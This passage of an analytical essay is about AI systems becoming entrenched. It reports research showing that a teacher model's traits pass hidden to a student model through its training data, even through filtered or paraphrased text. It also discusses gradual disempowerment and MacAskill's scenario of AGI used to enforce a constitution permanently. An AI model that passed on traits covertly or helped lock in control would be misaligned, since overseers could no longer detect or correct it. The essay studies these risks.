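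Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find it when they trained all the weights of a small model. They also tested how similar the teacher and student have to be. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student did, and how much that preference typically rose in those cases. The comparison students had teachers without the preference. The first four rows are for Pythia, a family of small open models.

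| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison student (%) | Typical rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18 | 1.9 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14 | 2.5 |

The effect therefore does not require a shared origin, but it is usually weak without one. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap in larger models. After training on a million sequences from a Qwen model that favoured cats, another copy of Qwen named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, while a Llama model did so in a few per cent.

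Removing suspicious content from training data doesn't reliably prevent one model's biases from transferring to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a student model was trained on a biased teacher model's faithful paraphrases of other people's text. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. The paper suggests that developers should instead track which model wrote their training data and test that model for unwanted traits.

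None of these experiments tested whether a mistaken factual belief, such as one about blood-pressure drugs, passes on in the same way as a fondness for dolphins. The risk is greatest when a developer makes the successor by fine-tuning the predecessor's base model on the predecessor's output. Training the successor from new random weights, on text the predecessor did not write, would avoid most of this risk.

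Even a successor that retains nothing from the old model can have the same gaps in its evidence. If the old model gave every patient policy A, the health service's records contain a million results for A and none for B. A new model that learns from those records has no more reason to try B than the old one had.

### Systems that people will not give up

A system's users may also resist its replacement. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Many users who had grown attached to the older model protested, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite another campaign to keep it.

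Attachment delayed the retirement by about six months but did not prevent it. A company can disappoint a minority of its customers more easily than a health service can stop using the system that chooses its drugs. But the health service's staff may feel no affection for the system, and their reasons for keeping it would be practical.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how practical dependence on AI could build up without anyone intending it. As AI systems' decisions become faster and better, firms that insist on close human oversight will lose ground to firms that do not. Once employers and workers expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to invest in the skills it requires, which makes the handover more likely and harder to undo. In the health service, the pharmacists who used to compare drugs would retire and not be replaced. After fifteen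 years, perhaps nobody on the staff could do the delegate's job or tell whether the delegate was doing it badly.

The same competition could work against an entrenched delegate, since a firm whose AI keeps outdated views should lose to one with a better system. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about people losing influence to AI in general, so it doesn't imply that any particular system will last. But competitive pressure is weak in a public body with no rival, and even a private firm will hesitate if changing systems is expensive for both the firm and the developer. A health service could preserve its ability to switch by paying a small team to go on assessing some drugs without the delegate, though that expense would look wasteful in every year when the two agreed.

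### Could AI preserve a goal for centuries?

Some researchers argue that AI could make entrenchment last much longer than any human institution has lasted. The main statement of this argument is *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. The paper defines a feature of the world as locked in when there was real uncertainty about its long-run future and an event removes most of that uncertainty.

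In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a dominant government could use AGI to make its constitution last for ever. The government would train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal, then give it the power to do so. It would store copies of the AGI's weights in many places, so that no accident could destroy them all. The working versions would go on learning, and their goals might drift, so the government would reload the original from time to time to check them. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution meant.

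In MacAskill's account, values have changed through history partly because powerful people die and can't fully control what their successors think. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind, or training a close imitation of it, and filling the party, the police and the army with copies. A government that could also design its citizens' preferences would hardly need the police. Its leaders would not need permanent control at the start, because they could use ten years of secure power to secure the next twenty, and use those twenty to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. He expects events this century to reduce uncertainty about the long-run value of the future, measured as variance, by about a third.

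Most of this concerns values, and an AGI that enforced an old constitution could still accept every new fact about medicine. MacAskill does give one example of rigid belief, in which a zealot who can edit their own mind chooses to be certain of their religion. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can lower a probability of exactly 1. No human expert can become this certain by an act of will, but a developer could build such certainty into a delegate by writing a claim into its software as a fixed assumption.

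The standard objection is that human affairs have always changed, so the effects of anything done now will fade. MacAskill answers that the causes of change could end. Rulers who did not die would not lose power through succession, a power that ruled the whole world would have no rivals, and a civilisation that had made every discovery would face no more surprises from technology. History could therefore be unpredictable now and still settle into one lasting state.

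Others have been more doubtful. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky identified the idea that societies could stay stable for billions of years as a weak point in his own argument about AI, and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He could then cite only informal notes by Riedel, which *AGI and Lock-in* later expanded. Robin Hanson, who expects complex minds to grow fragile with experience, has objected that immortality alone would not keep a ruler's values stable. Reloading an unchanged original avoids this problem, but the original has no information about anything that has happened since its training. Before it can judge a case about a new technology, someone has to explain the technology to it, and whoever writes the explanation can influence the verdict.

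The mechanism also requires a way to give an AI exactly the intended goal, which developers do not yet have, and a government strong enough to prevent any later change of mind. A drug delegate has no army, and a legislature can abolish it. The argument is therefore fairly good evidence that AI could remove some old limits on entrenchment, but weak evidence that an ordinary delegate would become permanent. Escape velocity could still occur on a smaller scale if a delegate with a five-year contract also drafted the criteria for awarding the next contract.

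### Whether turnover is worth keeping

If values and institutions could last indefinitely, it matters whether generational change has been beneficial. MacAskill suggests that Planck's principle might apply to morality as well as to science. Progress may need new people who form their views without too much direction from their elders, and a society that designs its successors could end up without such people. Elon Musk has argued more crudely that people have to die for society to progress because they seldom change their minds.

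One reply is that people often change their minds. Opinion on same-sex marriage shifted within many people's lifetimes, and age had little to do with how readily most British scientists accepted Darwin's theory. If some of older people's resistance comes from ageing brains, medicine might be able to treat it without anyone having to die. Turnover removes good ideas along with bad ones, and the next generation may not be wiser. As MacAskill notes, someone who values liberal democracy might think it reckless to leave open the chance of a fascist future.

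The case for turnover is stronger in ethics than in science. Experts who are wrong about a drug eventually see patients who don't recover, so evidence can correct their belief while they are still in post, provided somebody tries the alternative. There may never be such definite evidence against a mistaken value. The people who hold it will judge the results by that same value and find them satisfactory, so it may take someone with different values to see the mistake.

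Turnover also removes people from power, and fixed terms of office can do that without anyone dying. A health service could likewise replace its delegate every five years. But a new generation of people brings views that nobody chose for it, whereas a developer chooses what a new model learns. If the same developer trains each replacement to satisfy the same ministry, the service may never get a new opinion.
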